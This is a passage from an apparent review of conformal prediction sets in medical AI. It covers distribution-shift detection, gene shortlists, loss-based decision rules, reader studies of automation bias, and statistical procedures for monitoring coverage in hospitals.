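Olsson and colleagues compared the sets with human disagreement on 87 biopsies that 23 specialist pathologists had graded independently. The sets contained 65% of the pathologists' individual votes at 67% confidence and 83% at 80% confidence, and sets with more than one grade usually had two. The researchers conclude that the system's uncertainty closely approximates the pathologists' own. The figures support this only on average, because they could be the same even if the sets were large for biopsies on which the pathologists agreed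 and small for those on which they disagreed. A better test would compare set size with the spread of votes on each biopsy.

### Detecting new scanners and laboratories

A run of unusual results can also be a reason to stop and check the whole system. Olsson and colleagues used conformal prediction to test whether slides from a new source differed from the calibration data. In their cleanest test, they used 449 slides digitised on two scanners and trained the system on images from only one scanner. The sets were valid for images from that scanner, but for the same slides on the other scanner, they missed the true label more often than allowed at every error rate the researchers chose.

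They detected such differences with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t \big|F_{\text{cal}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\big|$$

Here $F_{\text{cal}}(t)$ is the share of calibration results at or below $t$, and $F_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the corresponding share for the new cases. The researchers drew random samples of increasing size to estimate how many new biopsies the test needs.

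| What differed from the training data | Biopsies available | Biopsies needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 449 | 49 |
| Scanner and laboratory (Karolinska University Hospital) | 330 | 10 |
| Scanner, laboratory and grading pathologists (Stavanger University Hospital) | 1,220 | 12 |

These small numbers are encouraging, but they reflect how large the differences were. With 10 new cases, the gap $D$ must reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 49 cases about 0.2. Detecting a subtler change, such as a slow drift in staining, could take hundreds of cases.

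The test also doesn't identify the cause. The two outside hospitals differed from the calibration data in their patients as well as their equipment. Benign biopsies made up 33% of the Karolinska slides and 71% of the Stavanger ones, against 56% in calibration. Only the paired slides show that a scanner alone was responsible.

After an alarm, the laboratory should stop accepting one-label sets until someone has checked and recalibrated the system. Reviewing only the two-label sets would not be enough, because the one-label sets may be wrong too. For the same reason, pathologists at a hospital with a new scanner should read all of the first 50 or so biopsies.

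### A short list of genes

Referring every patient whose prediction set has more than one label makes little sense when a classifier has dozens of labels, because that would mean referring nearly everyone. A small set with several labels can still be useful if it narrows the choice of next test.

*Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* (Pontikos, Woof and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind. Inherited retinal diseases damage the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and each usually comes from a fault in a single gene. Eye2Gene combines 15 networks that use three kinds of retinal scan to predict which of 63 genes is responsible. The researchers trained it on 2,451 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and calibrated its prediction sets on 677 others.

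With a 90% coverage target, the sets averaged 8.1 genes and contained the right one for 90.5% of patients. A fixed list of the five most probable genes contained it for 83.9%. Unlike a fixed list, the sets can also be shorter for patients with a distinctive disease.

Doctors would struggle to produce such a list from the images alone. The researchers gave eight specialists one scan from each of 50 patients and asked them to name the five most likely genes out of 36. Their lists contained the right gene 29.5% of the time on average. The part of Eye2Gene that handles this type of scan reached 76%, with all 63 genes to choose from. In practice, the specialists would also have had the patient's history and other tests.

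Pontikos and colleagues expect doctors to use the predictions to decide whether to order a genetic test, which one, and how to interpret the results. Sequencing turns up many variants, and one in a gene that fits the scans is more likely to be the cause. A wrong gene on the list does limited harm because the test then confirms or rejects the prediction.

A missing gene is more serious, and the sets can never include a gene outside the 63. Scientists have linked 281 genes to inherited retinal diseases. Pontikos and colleagues estimate that the 63 account for over 90% of patients whose gene doctors have identified, but perhaps only 54% to 63% of all patients. If the sets cover 90.5% of patients with one of the 63 genes, they would contain the right gene for about 49% to 57% of all patients. A doctor should therefore not rule out a gene just because the set omits it. Accuracy also varied by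 hospital, with the right gene in the top five for 70.4% of patients in Tokyo and 93.9% in São Paulo. The average coverage may therefore not hold at a particular clinic.

### Choosing the safest action

For some sets, the best response is a particular treatment or test rather than a referral or a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set, unlike a single prediction with a probability, gives its user no measure of risk. A doctor who has only the set {pneumonia, COVID-19} can't weigh the two diagnoses by how likely they are, but can still prepare for the worse one.

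Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, developed this into a rule. If $\ell(a,y)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the true diagnosis is $y$, the doctor finds each action's greatest loss over the diagnoses in the set $S$, then takes the action for which it is smallest:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \max_{y \in S} \; \ell(a,y)$$

The rule suits someone who wants a good result in a share 1 − α of cases and doesn't mind how bad the others are. In medicine the others matter a great deal. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore add a penalty for the diagnoses outside the set. They choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss,

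$$L_S(a;\alpha) = \ell^{\text{in}}_S(a) + \alpha\,\big(\ell^{\text{out}}_S(a) - \ell^{\text{in}}_S(a)\big)^+$$

where $\ell^{\text{in}}_S(a)$ is the greatest loss from action $a$ inside the set and $\ell^{\text{out}}_S(a)$ the greatest loss outside it. The formula comes from imagining the least favourable case that coverage allows, in which the worst diagnosis in the set has probability 1 − α and the worst one outside has probability α.

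They tested the rule on chest X-rays in four categories with four possible actions, using two sets of losses. The first came from Kiyani and colleagues. The second multiplied the losses for the most serious mistakes by ten, which gives these values:

| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
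| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose an X-ray has the set {normal} at an α of 0.05. Doing nothing has no loss if the set is right and a loss of 100 if the patient has pneumonia or COVID-19, so its worst-case expected loss is 0.05 × 100, or 5. More tests would have a loss of 6, so the rule recommends doing nothing. At an α of 0.10, the worst-case expected loss of doing nothing doubles to 10, and the rule recommends more tests. The same one-label set therefore leads to different actions depending on how often the sets may be wrong. The next table applies the formula to other sets.

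| Set | Original losses, α = 0.05 | Higher losses, α = 0.02 | Higher losses, α = 0.05 | Higher losses, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {normal} | no action | no action | no action | more tests |
| {pneumonia} | antibiotics | antibiotics | more tests | more tests |
| {COVID-19} | quarantine | quarantine | more tests | more tests |
| {pneumonia, COVID-19} | more tests | more tests | more tests | more tests |

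With the original losses, Wang and Dobriban found that their full method, which also designs the sets around the losses, had a slightly higher average loss than Kiyani and colleagues' method but made fewer critical mistakes. A critical mistake is choosing the worst possible action for the patient's true diagnosis. Trusting the classifier's probabilities after a correction gave the lowest average loss but many more critical mistakes. With the higher losses, Kiyani and colleagues' method got much worse as α increased, while Wang and Dobriban's stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes.

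The published losses may explain that last result. Further testing has a loss of at most 6, and once α is above 0.06, the formula selects it for every possible set, so a hospital would test everyone regardless of the set. Developers who want the sets to guide treatment need an α low enough that a one-label set can justify acting on it. With these losses, that means below about 0.03 for COVID-19 and 0.045 for pneumonia.

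The researchers also chose the losses themselves, and no patient was treated according to the rule. A hospital would have to agree on how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a needless test. It would also have to account for its limited capacity, because an extra test does more harm when the scanner has a waiting list.

The rule can be too cautious because it assumes that the whole error rate α falls on the most harmful diagnosis outside the set, even if that disease is very rare. It can also be not cautious enough, because its worst-case limit requires coverage of 1 − α for each image, while conformal prediction guarantees this only on average, as Wang and Dobriban acknowledge. For image C, the melanoma with the set {nevus}, the rule would recommend the same action as for an ordinary mole.

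## Testing the sets with clinicians

Referral plans and decision rules rely on doctors using prediction sets as the developers intended. A *reader study* can test whether they do. In such a study, clinicians use different kinds of help to diagnose cases whose true diagnosis the researchers already know. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reader study in which clinicians diagnosed patients' images with conformal prediction sets. The available evidence comes from experiments with members of the public and from studies of clinicians who received other kinds of AI advice.

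### What a reader study has to compare

Doctors might do better with prediction sets simply because any advice helps, or because a list reminds them of alternatives. A study needs several groups to find out whether the varying size of the sets also helps. Each group would see something different for image B, whose probabilities were 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21.

| Group | Advice for image B | What the group is for |
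|---|---|---|
| No advice | none | Shows what doctors achieve alone |
| One label | nevus | Shows the effect of a plain answer |
| One label with its probability | nevus, 0.48 | Shows whether a stated probability conveys enough doubt |
| Fixed list of two | nevus, melanoma | Shows the effect of seeing alternatives |
| Prediction set | nevus, melanoma, keratosis | Shows the effect of a list that grows with doubt |

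The fixed lists and the prediction sets should contain the true diagnosis equally often. Otherwise one of them could win just by being longer.

The study also has to report results separately for sets that contain the true diagnosis and sets that miss it. If $c$ is coverage, and $a_{\text{hit}}$ and $a_{\text{miss}}$ are the doctors' accuracy with the two kinds of set, overall accuracy is

$$A = c\,a_{\text{hit}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{miss}}$$

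Suppose doctors working alone are right for 70% of 1,000 patients. They then use prediction sets with 90% coverage, which contain the correct diagnosis for 900 patients and miss it for 100. If the doctors are right for 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, their overall accuracy rises to 76%, and errors fall from 300 to 240. But if doctors alone would also have been right for 70% of the second group, errors in that group double from 30 to 60.

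*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow wrong advice from a machine. Researchers can measure it by comparing clinicians' accuracy on the same cases with wrong advice and with no advice. A reader study should report this bias along with overall accuracy, the number of missed cases of each dangerous disease, and the time per case.

A realistic sample contains few sets that miss the truth. A doctor who reads 50 cases at 90% coverage will see only about five, and perhaps none of those patients will have melanoma. Researchers can add more such cases, but then the sets no longer have the coverage that the doctors expect. Cresswell and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier experiment by Babbar and others, who picked the images by hand. Researchers who add difficult cases should tell the doctors the coverage for the cases they will see, then use the formula above to estimate accuracy at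 normal coverage.

### Prediction sets against fixed lists

The clearest test of variable set size is the randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues. They recruited 600 people online, 450 for the main trial and 150 for follow-up tests, and collected 42,500 answers. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

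In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a list of the classifier's three most probable labels, and 50 saw RAPS sets calibrated to the same coverage as the lists. The last two columns below show how much more accurate people with sets were, in standard deviations between participants.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Coverage of sets | Average set size | Advantage over no help | Advantage over three labels |
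|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 20 labels | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions, 10 labels | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names, 20 labels | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six advantages were statistically significant. An advantage of 0.5 means the average person with sets did better than about 69% of people with fixed lists. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with three labels.

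The sets did not consistently save time. People given sets were significantly faster than the other groups only in the name task, and in the emotion task the people without help were fastest. Reading a list takes time, which may cancel out the time saved by having fewer labels to consider.

The sets tended to improve accuracy at every size, but they helped most when they contained a single label, and these one-label sets accounted for most of the gain. In a follow-up test on emotions, the researchers made the sets larger at the same target coverage, with an average of 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before at any given set size, but they received fewer one-label sets.

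This is a problem for using set size as a safety warning. If people gain most from one-label sets, they gain most by accepting the classifier's confident answers, and the set gives no warning when a confident answer is wrong. The experiment does support using large sets to identify cases that need more time, because people without help also did worse on the questions with large sets. The researchers had not originally planned these analyses by set size, and they report no significance tests for them.

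The participants knew the stated coverage and were free to ignore the sets. They chose an answer from the set 95% of the time for objects, 92% for emotions and 99% for names, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With fixed lists, they stayed within the list slightly more often for objects and emotions than the coverage justified. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that variable size may help people see when to trust a set. But the similar percentages don't show that people rejected the right sets. Someone who rejected 8% of the emotion sets at random would have the same overall rate but reject only 8% of the sets that lacked the correct answer.

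The classifier alone was more accurate than people who were given prediction sets in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, the gap was eight percentage points. The sets didn't show the classifier's probabilities or its ranking of the labels, so participants couldn't tell which label had the highest probability.

Prediction sets can also make people worse at recognizing a category that the classifier handles poorly. People shown sets tended to do worse than people without help on bandages, batteries and several other objects that the classifier often got wrong. Similarly, a tool that often misses melanoma could make a dermatologist worse at finding it.

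The study also differed from a clinic in that participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. A radiologist may wait months for the final diagnosis, or never hear it.

### Unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with probabilities, which the first trial had not done. The researchers asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants received either no advice, the classifier's first choice with its probability, its first ten choices with their probabilities, or a RAPS set designed for 95% coverage. The researchers had altered 12 of the 16 photographs with blur or artificial snow or frost, so that they differed from the images used to train the classifier.

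Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets, but it varied widely with the kind of image. For hard but undamaged photographs whose sets averaged 8 labels, people were right 74% of the time with sets, 65% with ten labels and 56% with one. When the sets for hard photographs averaged about 52 labels, accuracy with sets was only 53%. For damaged photographs that were easy to classify, the order reversed, and accuracy was 90% with one label, 86% with ten and 80% with sets.

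The hard, damaged photographs are most like the unfamiliar images that worry hospital staff. The table shows how often people were right and, in brackets, how often the advice contained the right label.

| Average set size | No advice | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) |

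In the first row, the sets nearly doubled people's accuracy. In the second, they made no difference to accuracy, even though they contained the right label for nine photographs in ten. Someone given a set of 91 labels still has to do most of the work of choosing the right one.

The most worrying result is in the second row, where people who saw ten-label lists were right 22 percentage points less often than people with no advice. These lists usually lacked the right answer. A single label was wrong even more often but lowered accuracy by only 11 points, possibly because people look elsewhere when a label is obviously wrong but keep searching a list of ten plausible ones. In the one-label group, 60% of participants said they had used the search tool to find a better match, compared with less than 30% in the groups with longer lists.

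This suggests that a long prediction set that misses the diagnosis could mislead a doctor more than a single wrong answer would. The evidence is thin, because each row of the table is based on ten photographs. The experiment also barely tested sets that miss the diagnosis, because the sets kept 90% coverage even on the damaged photographs the researchers selected. Zhang and colleagues call for experiments in which coverage fails. Coverage can fail completely in a clinic, as it did for the bladder cancers in the tests of TRUECAM.

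People given sets rarely chose answers outside them. For the damaged photographs, 48% of them took every answer from the set, compared with 25% of people given ten labels and 3% of people given one. That was reasonable when the sets were nearly always right, but a doctor with the same habit would risk misdiagnosing patients when the sets are less reliable.

Asking readers which kind of advice they prefer wouldn't reveal such problems. Participants said they would pay an average of $1.70 to have the same advice again when it was one label, $1.84 when it was ten labels and $1.78 when it was a set.

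### Making people choose from the set

If people reject good sets and accept bad ones, a designer might require them to choose from the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared a strict system, in which people had to pick a label from the set, with a lenient one that also offered "Other". They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 members of the public, who sorted noisy photographs into 16 everyday categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

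The strict system gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at all the competitive error rates. This is surprising at first, because a person who must choose from the set is certain to be wrong whenever the set misses the truth. But good sets greatly outnumber bad ones. Let $w$ be the share of bad sets that people correct when they are free to leave, and $r$ the share of good sets where that freedom turns a right answer into a wrong one. Freedom improves accuracy only if

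$$(1-c)\,w > c\,r$$

At 90% coverage, $w$ must be more than nine times $r$. If people who are free to answer outside the set lose the right answer in 3% of the cases where the set contains it, they have to find it in more than 27% of the cases where the set doesn't to make up for the loss.

The result is a poor argument for restricting doctors to the prediction set. The participants had only the noisy photograph, while a doctor may also know that a mole has doubled in size since last month. A doctor who uses this information well could have a much higher $w$. The comparison also counts every error equally, even a missed cancer. A strict system would force the doctor to make that error on image C, the melanoma with the set {nevus}.

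Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also used people's answers to choose the error rate. A calibration set of 120 photographs allows only 120 different thresholds, but testing each one separately would take many answers. The researchers reduced the number needed by assuming that a shorter set never makes a person do worse, as long as it still contains the true label.

Under the assumption, someone who answers correctly from a set of five labels would also have been right with any shorter set that still contains the true label. If they answer wrongly although the true label is there, they would also have been wrong with any longer set. Thresholds whose sets leave out the true label count as failures without anyone answering, because the strict system doesn't allow answers outside the set. If each test uses the middle of the remaining thresholds, every answer settles about half of them, so roughly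 seven answers can replace 120.

This could be useful in a study with doctors, whose time costs far more than online volunteers' time. Even the lay study cost £7,150. Participants did better on average with smaller sets that contained the correct answer, except when the photographs were very easy. However, nobody can observe what the same person would have answered with a different set. The method also searches for the highest average accuracy. Before using it, a clinic would have to replace average accuracy with a measure that counts a missed melanoma as worse than a needless biopsy.

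### Wrong advice and withheld advice in hospital cases

None of these participants was a clinician reading a patient's images. The nearest clinical evidence comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a study of what happens when software withholds doubtful advice. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, with a median of five years in practice. The cases were 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and one patient can have several at once.

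Each clinician read nine cases, which included the patient's history, test results and chest X-ray. The first three came without advice. For the other six, an AI model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes. At least one score was misleading in three of those six cases. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

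For the conditions with misleading scores, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without advice and 50% of the time when they saw the scores. The drop was statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between patients and between clinicians. With the scores, clinicians gave more unnecessary treatments and left out more necessary ones.

Withholding the misleading scores recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then failed to treat a condition significantly more often than they had without any AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily. A system can therefore reduce the accuracy lost to wrong advice and still increase the errors that may do the most harm.

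The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld score was not evidence for or against the condition. They may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was unlikely, or settled for a diagnosis whose score they could see. Either way, they did not behave as they had without AI. Many simulations assume that clinicians will behave the same way in both situations, and the calculation for referred prostate biopsies relied on a similar assumption, that pathologists would have expert accuracy. The result is also a reason for caution about hiding low-confidence predictions, which two of the clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues suggested software should sometimes do.

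The study's conditions favoured withholding scores more than a real hospital's would. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, then added some correct scores so that about 11% of the hidden ones were right. A real system has to rely on the model's uncertainty. On the abdominal CT images, the classifier's first choice was right for about 59% of the larger sets, so a rule that hid the first choice for those sets would have withheld more correct answers than wrong ones, while still showing all the confident errors.

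Another limitation is that the cases without advice always came first, so any fatigue or practice would have affected the later ones. These results are also for treatments, although the planned main outcome was the accuracy of diagnoses. The study can't show how doctors would respond to a list of possible diagnoses, which gives them more information than a message that the model has declined to answer.

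Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested another way of expressing doubt. Their method tries to reconstruct a patient's data from the classifier's internal summary of them, on the theory that a poor reconstruction means an unfamiliar patient. The uncertainty score is

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

where $x_j$ is one item of data, such as age, $\hat{x}_j$ is its reconstruction, and $\omega_j$ is the item's share of influence on the prediction. Because the score is a sum, a doctor can see how much each item contributed.

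In one example, the classifier wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty score was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said the entry was insufficient because doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. A prediction set of {cancer, no cancer} would have shown that the classifier was uncertain, but not that doctors should ask about his smoking.

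In a study with medical experts, Wang and colleagues found that adding these explanations to the scores raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones. This implies that experts who saw only the scores could trust incorrect predictions too much. Set size is also a single number without an explanation, so developers should check whether it has the same weakness.

### Why the best use of a set is unclear

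In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Jessica Hullman and others argue that there is no single correct way for a doctor to act on a prediction set, because the set does not include a measure of risk. They see this as a deeper problem for researchers than the lack of clinical trials.

Suppose 75% of a clinic's patients have a nevus, 20% a keratosis and 5% a melanoma. A patient's set is {nevus, melanoma}, and the sets have 90% coverage. The table shows what four doctors might conclude if they relied on the set and their knowledge of the clinic. The first three use strategies the paper describes for updating beliefs, and the fourth uses the worst-case rule from Kiyani and colleagues.

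| How the doctor reads the set | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|
| Gives the set 90% and divides it according to how common each diagnosis is | 0.90 × 5/80, or about 6% |
| Treats both diagnoses as equally likely and rules out the rest | 50% |
| Knows that 30 of the last 100 patients with this set had melanoma | 30% |
| Plans for the worst diagnosis in the set | not needed |

A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 10% would send this patient home under the first reading, because the set barely changes the risk from the clinic's average of 5%. Under the other readings, the doctor would order a biopsy, assuming that missing a melanoma is the worst outcome.

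The third reading uses the most relevant information, and a hospital could print such frequencies beside each set. A busy clinic might gather enough cases for each set if there are three labels, since these allow only eight sets, including the empty one. But eight labels allow 256 sets, and most would be too rare for a reliable estimate.

A well-calibrated probability causes less confusion. If a doctor knows nothing beyond what the classifier used, a 30% chance of melanoma is all the doctor needs to weigh the options. But doctors usually know more, and Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability can be calibrated for the classifier's data and still be wrong once the doctor takes the patient's history into account. They think this problem affects any advice from a model, and recommend designing the advice around information that is available to the doctor but not to the model.

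They also warn that users mistake average coverage for a statement about the case in front of them. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues encouraged this mistake. Participants in the emotion task read that there was "a 92% probability" that the answer was one of the listed labels, but 92% was only the average coverage. A reader study should instead tell doctors how often sets of the size shown have contained the correct label.

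The paper's other objection is to using accuracy as the measure of success. A doctor can make a sensible decision and still turn out to be wrong, because some patients with features typical of melanoma have psoriasis. Some errors are also more harmful than others. Two groups of doctors could each choose the best action for 90 of 100 patients, and so have the same accuracy. With the higher losses from the chest X-ray example, the first group's total loss would be 1,000 if it left ten cases of pneumonia untreated, while the second's would be 60 if it ordered needless tests for ten healthy patients.

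The experiments partly address this concern. People became more accurate with prediction sets in all three tasks in the first trial, although nobody had told them how best to use a set. Hullman and colleagues accept that an unclear theory is no reason to avoid the method, since people don't make ideal use of probabilities either. But the first trial had no group that saw probabilities. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues did, and the sets were better than probabilities for some images and worse for others. The probabilities were also unreliable for the damaged photographs, which gave the sets an advantage they might not have with a better-calibrated classifier.

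## Keeping the sets valid in a working hospital

A tool that does well in a reader study can still fail in the hospital that buys it. The coverage guarantee holds only while new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A new scanner, laboratory, patient population or mix of diseases can break that exchangeability without anyone noticing, so the hospital needs to keep checking coverage and know what to do when it falls.

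### Two ways to lose coverage

Overall coverage is an average over diseases, weighted by how common each one is:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_y \pi_y\, c_y$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the share of patients with disease $y$, and $c_y$ is the coverage among them. A change in disease frequency alters $\pi_y$, while a change in the images alters $c_y$.

Researchers call the first kind of change *label shift*. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of a pandemic, in which a disease becomes much more common but looks the same in each patient. At the imaginary clinic described earlier, the sets contained the true label for 890 of 950 nevi and 10 of 50 melanomas. Suppose the clinic begins to take referrals, and 300 of every 1,000 patients now have melanoma. Coverage falls from 90% to 0.70 × 93.7% + 0.30 × 20%, or 71.6%, although the camera, classifier and threshold have not changed.

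Separate thresholds for each disease protect against label shift, because if coverage is 90% for every disease, it is 90% for any mix of them, but they don't protect against a change in the images. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of work on brain scans, lists typical causes of such changes between hospitals: magnets of different strengths (1.5, 3 or 7 tesla), each manufacturer's own scanning sequences, and different patients. In pathology, Olsson and colleagues found that coverage failed when the same slides were scanned on a second scanner, and Mehrtens and colleagues saw it fail at two new clinics. A new hospital often brings both label shift and a change in the images, and they need different fixes.

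### Why set size is a poor alarm

Watching for larger prediction sets can fail badly as a way to detect trouble, though a hospital can do it every day without knowing any diagnoses. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), by Michael Eniolade, shows this with laboratory results instead of images. Eniolade trained five classifiers on patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, to predict whether someone had chronic kidney disease. He calibrated LAC sets on 60 patients with a 90% target, then tested them on 61 more from Vellore and on 97 from a hospital in Boston. The shares of empty sets below follow from his published figures.

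| Classifier | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Average set size, Vellore | Average set size, Boston | One-label sets, Boston | Empty sets, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 1.07 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% | 1% |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 94% | 6% |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
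| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 0.97 | 0.47 | 47% | 53% |

No Boston patient got a set with both labels. With logistic regression, the sets became slightly smaller as coverage collapsed. Every patient got a single label, which was correct for 23 of the 97. That is also the number who had kidney disease, so the classifier had probably given everyone that diagnosis. A hospital that monitored average set size would have seen almost no change for three of the five classifiers.

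Empty sets were a better signal for the other two. With XGBoost, they rose from 2 of 61 patients to 51 of 97, an increase that anyone counting them would have noticed. Filling empty sets with the classifier's first choice would have hidden this warning as well.

The study's deployment checklist gave full marks for "interpretability" when at least 70% of sets had one label. Four of the five classifiers reached that level in Boston, where most of those labels were wrong. Eniolade himself warns that the share of one-label sets is useless without coverage.

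Eniolade names the lower share of patients with the disease (23.7% in Boston, 62.5% in Vellore) as the most direct cause of the poor calibration in Boston. That difference can't explain the loss of coverage. In Vellore, naive Bayes was right for all 23 test patients without the disease and 37 of the 38 with it, so if the Boston patients had looked the same, coverage would have stayed above 97% whatever share of them had the disease. The inputs must have changed. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing in Boston, and he filled them with typical values from Vellore. The Boston labels also came from a formula based on blood creatinine, so the definition of the disease may have differed. He presents the comparison as a stress test on a small demonstration dataset, and it is weak evidence of how far coverage would fall in an ordinary deployment.

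Statistical tests on the incoming data have a different weakness. They can detect a change without showing whether it matters. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Chorok Lee followed eight supply-chain classifiers through the first months of COVID-19. Standard detectors found a shift for all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77 percentage points, and its correlation with the detectors' readings was at most 0.19. In the worst cases, the classifiers became more confident as their coverage fell.

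Lee found that a classifier's reliance on its single most important input predicted the loss better, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was much weaker for neural networks (0.43), so this measure probably won't help with medical images. An alarm from a test like the one Olsson and colleagues used on new slides is a good reason to check coverage, but only confirmed diagnoses can show whether it has fallen.

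### A monitoring procedure

A hospital could proceed in five steps:

1. *Calibrate locally.* Before anyone uses the tool, collect several hundred confirmed cases from the hospital's own scanners and patients, with one image per patient, and compute the threshold from them.
2. *Run a silent trial.* Let the software process every new image for some weeks or months without showing the sets to doctors. Their diagnoses are then independent of the sets and can serve as a fair test.
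3. *Track what needs no diagnosis.* For each scanner, record the daily shares of empty, one-label and larger sets, how often each disease appears in them, and how many images the detector for unfamiliar images rejects. Compare these figures with the silent trial.
4. *Check coverage on confirmed cases* at fixed intervals, separately for each site and each dangerous disease.
5. *Suspend the tool by a rule written in advance.* A failed coverage check should stop it, and so should a new scanner, staining method or software version, until a fresh check passes.

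Step 4 has to be done separately at each hospital because an average across hospitals can hide a failure at one of them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of intensive-care records, points out that in a pooled check, high coverage at one hospital can offset low coverage at another. For example, two hospitals of equal size with coverage of 97% and 83% would average 90%.

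### What 100 confirmed cases can show

Suppose the hospital checks coverage on 100 confirmed cases, chosen at random from different patients. If true coverage is $c$, the standard deviation of the measured figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{100}}$$

In a check of 100 cases, the standard error of measured coverage is 3 percentage points if true coverage is 90%, so results between 84% and 96% are within normal sampling variation. If the sets contain the diagnosis in exactly 90 of the 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for true coverage runs from about 82% to 95%.

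A suspension rule has to allow for this. The table gives the chance that a check triggers two possible rules.

| True coverage | 17 or more misses | 20 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 85% | 33% | 11% |
| 80% | 81% | 54% |
| 70% | over 99% | 99% |

With monthly checks, suspending at 17 misses would stop a good tool in about 22% of years. Suspending at 20 would do so in about 2% of years, but if coverage fell to 80%, nearly half of the checks would not detect it. A sensible compromise is to suspend at 20 misses and confirm another 100 cases immediately if there are 17 to 19.

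Detecting a large drop in coverage takes far fewer cases. At 90% coverage, five or more misses in ten cases happen about 0.2% of the time. At the coverage seen in Boston, they would happen about 98% of the time. A hospital that has just installed a new scanner should therefore check the first ten confirmed cases without waiting for a hundred.

Coverage is harder to check for rare diseases. If 5 of the 100 patients have melanoma and the sets include it for all five, true coverage for melanoma could still be as low as 55%. The hospital has to combine melanoma cases from many months to get a more precise estimate.

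### Late and missing diagnoses

Confirmed diagnoses arrive late. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients a week and waits three weeks for pathology results. If a new camera lowers coverage from 90% to 80%, the clinic won't have its first 100 confirmed cases from that camera until four weeks after the switch. By then 400 patients have received prediction sets, and about 80 of those sets omit the correct diagnosis, instead of the expected 40.

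The delay also differs between diseases. A biopsy can confirm a melanoma within weeks, while a mole that doctors leave in place counts as harmless only after months without change. The cases confirmed first are therefore not a fair sample. The clinic should group patients by the date of the photograph and wait until nearly everyone in a group has a diagnosis before treating the group's coverage figure as final.

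A more serious bias arises when doctors confirm only the cases that the tool refers to them. Suppose 1,000 patients receive these sets:

| Sets | Number | Contain the diagnosis | Miss it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 800 | 680 | 120 | 85% |
| Several labels | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 87% |

If the hospital orders further tests only for patients whose prediction sets contain several labels, it measures 95% coverage for those patients and doesn't detect the 120 one-label sets that omit the correct label.

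The remedy is to confirm a random sample of the one-label cases as well, and weight each group by its true size:

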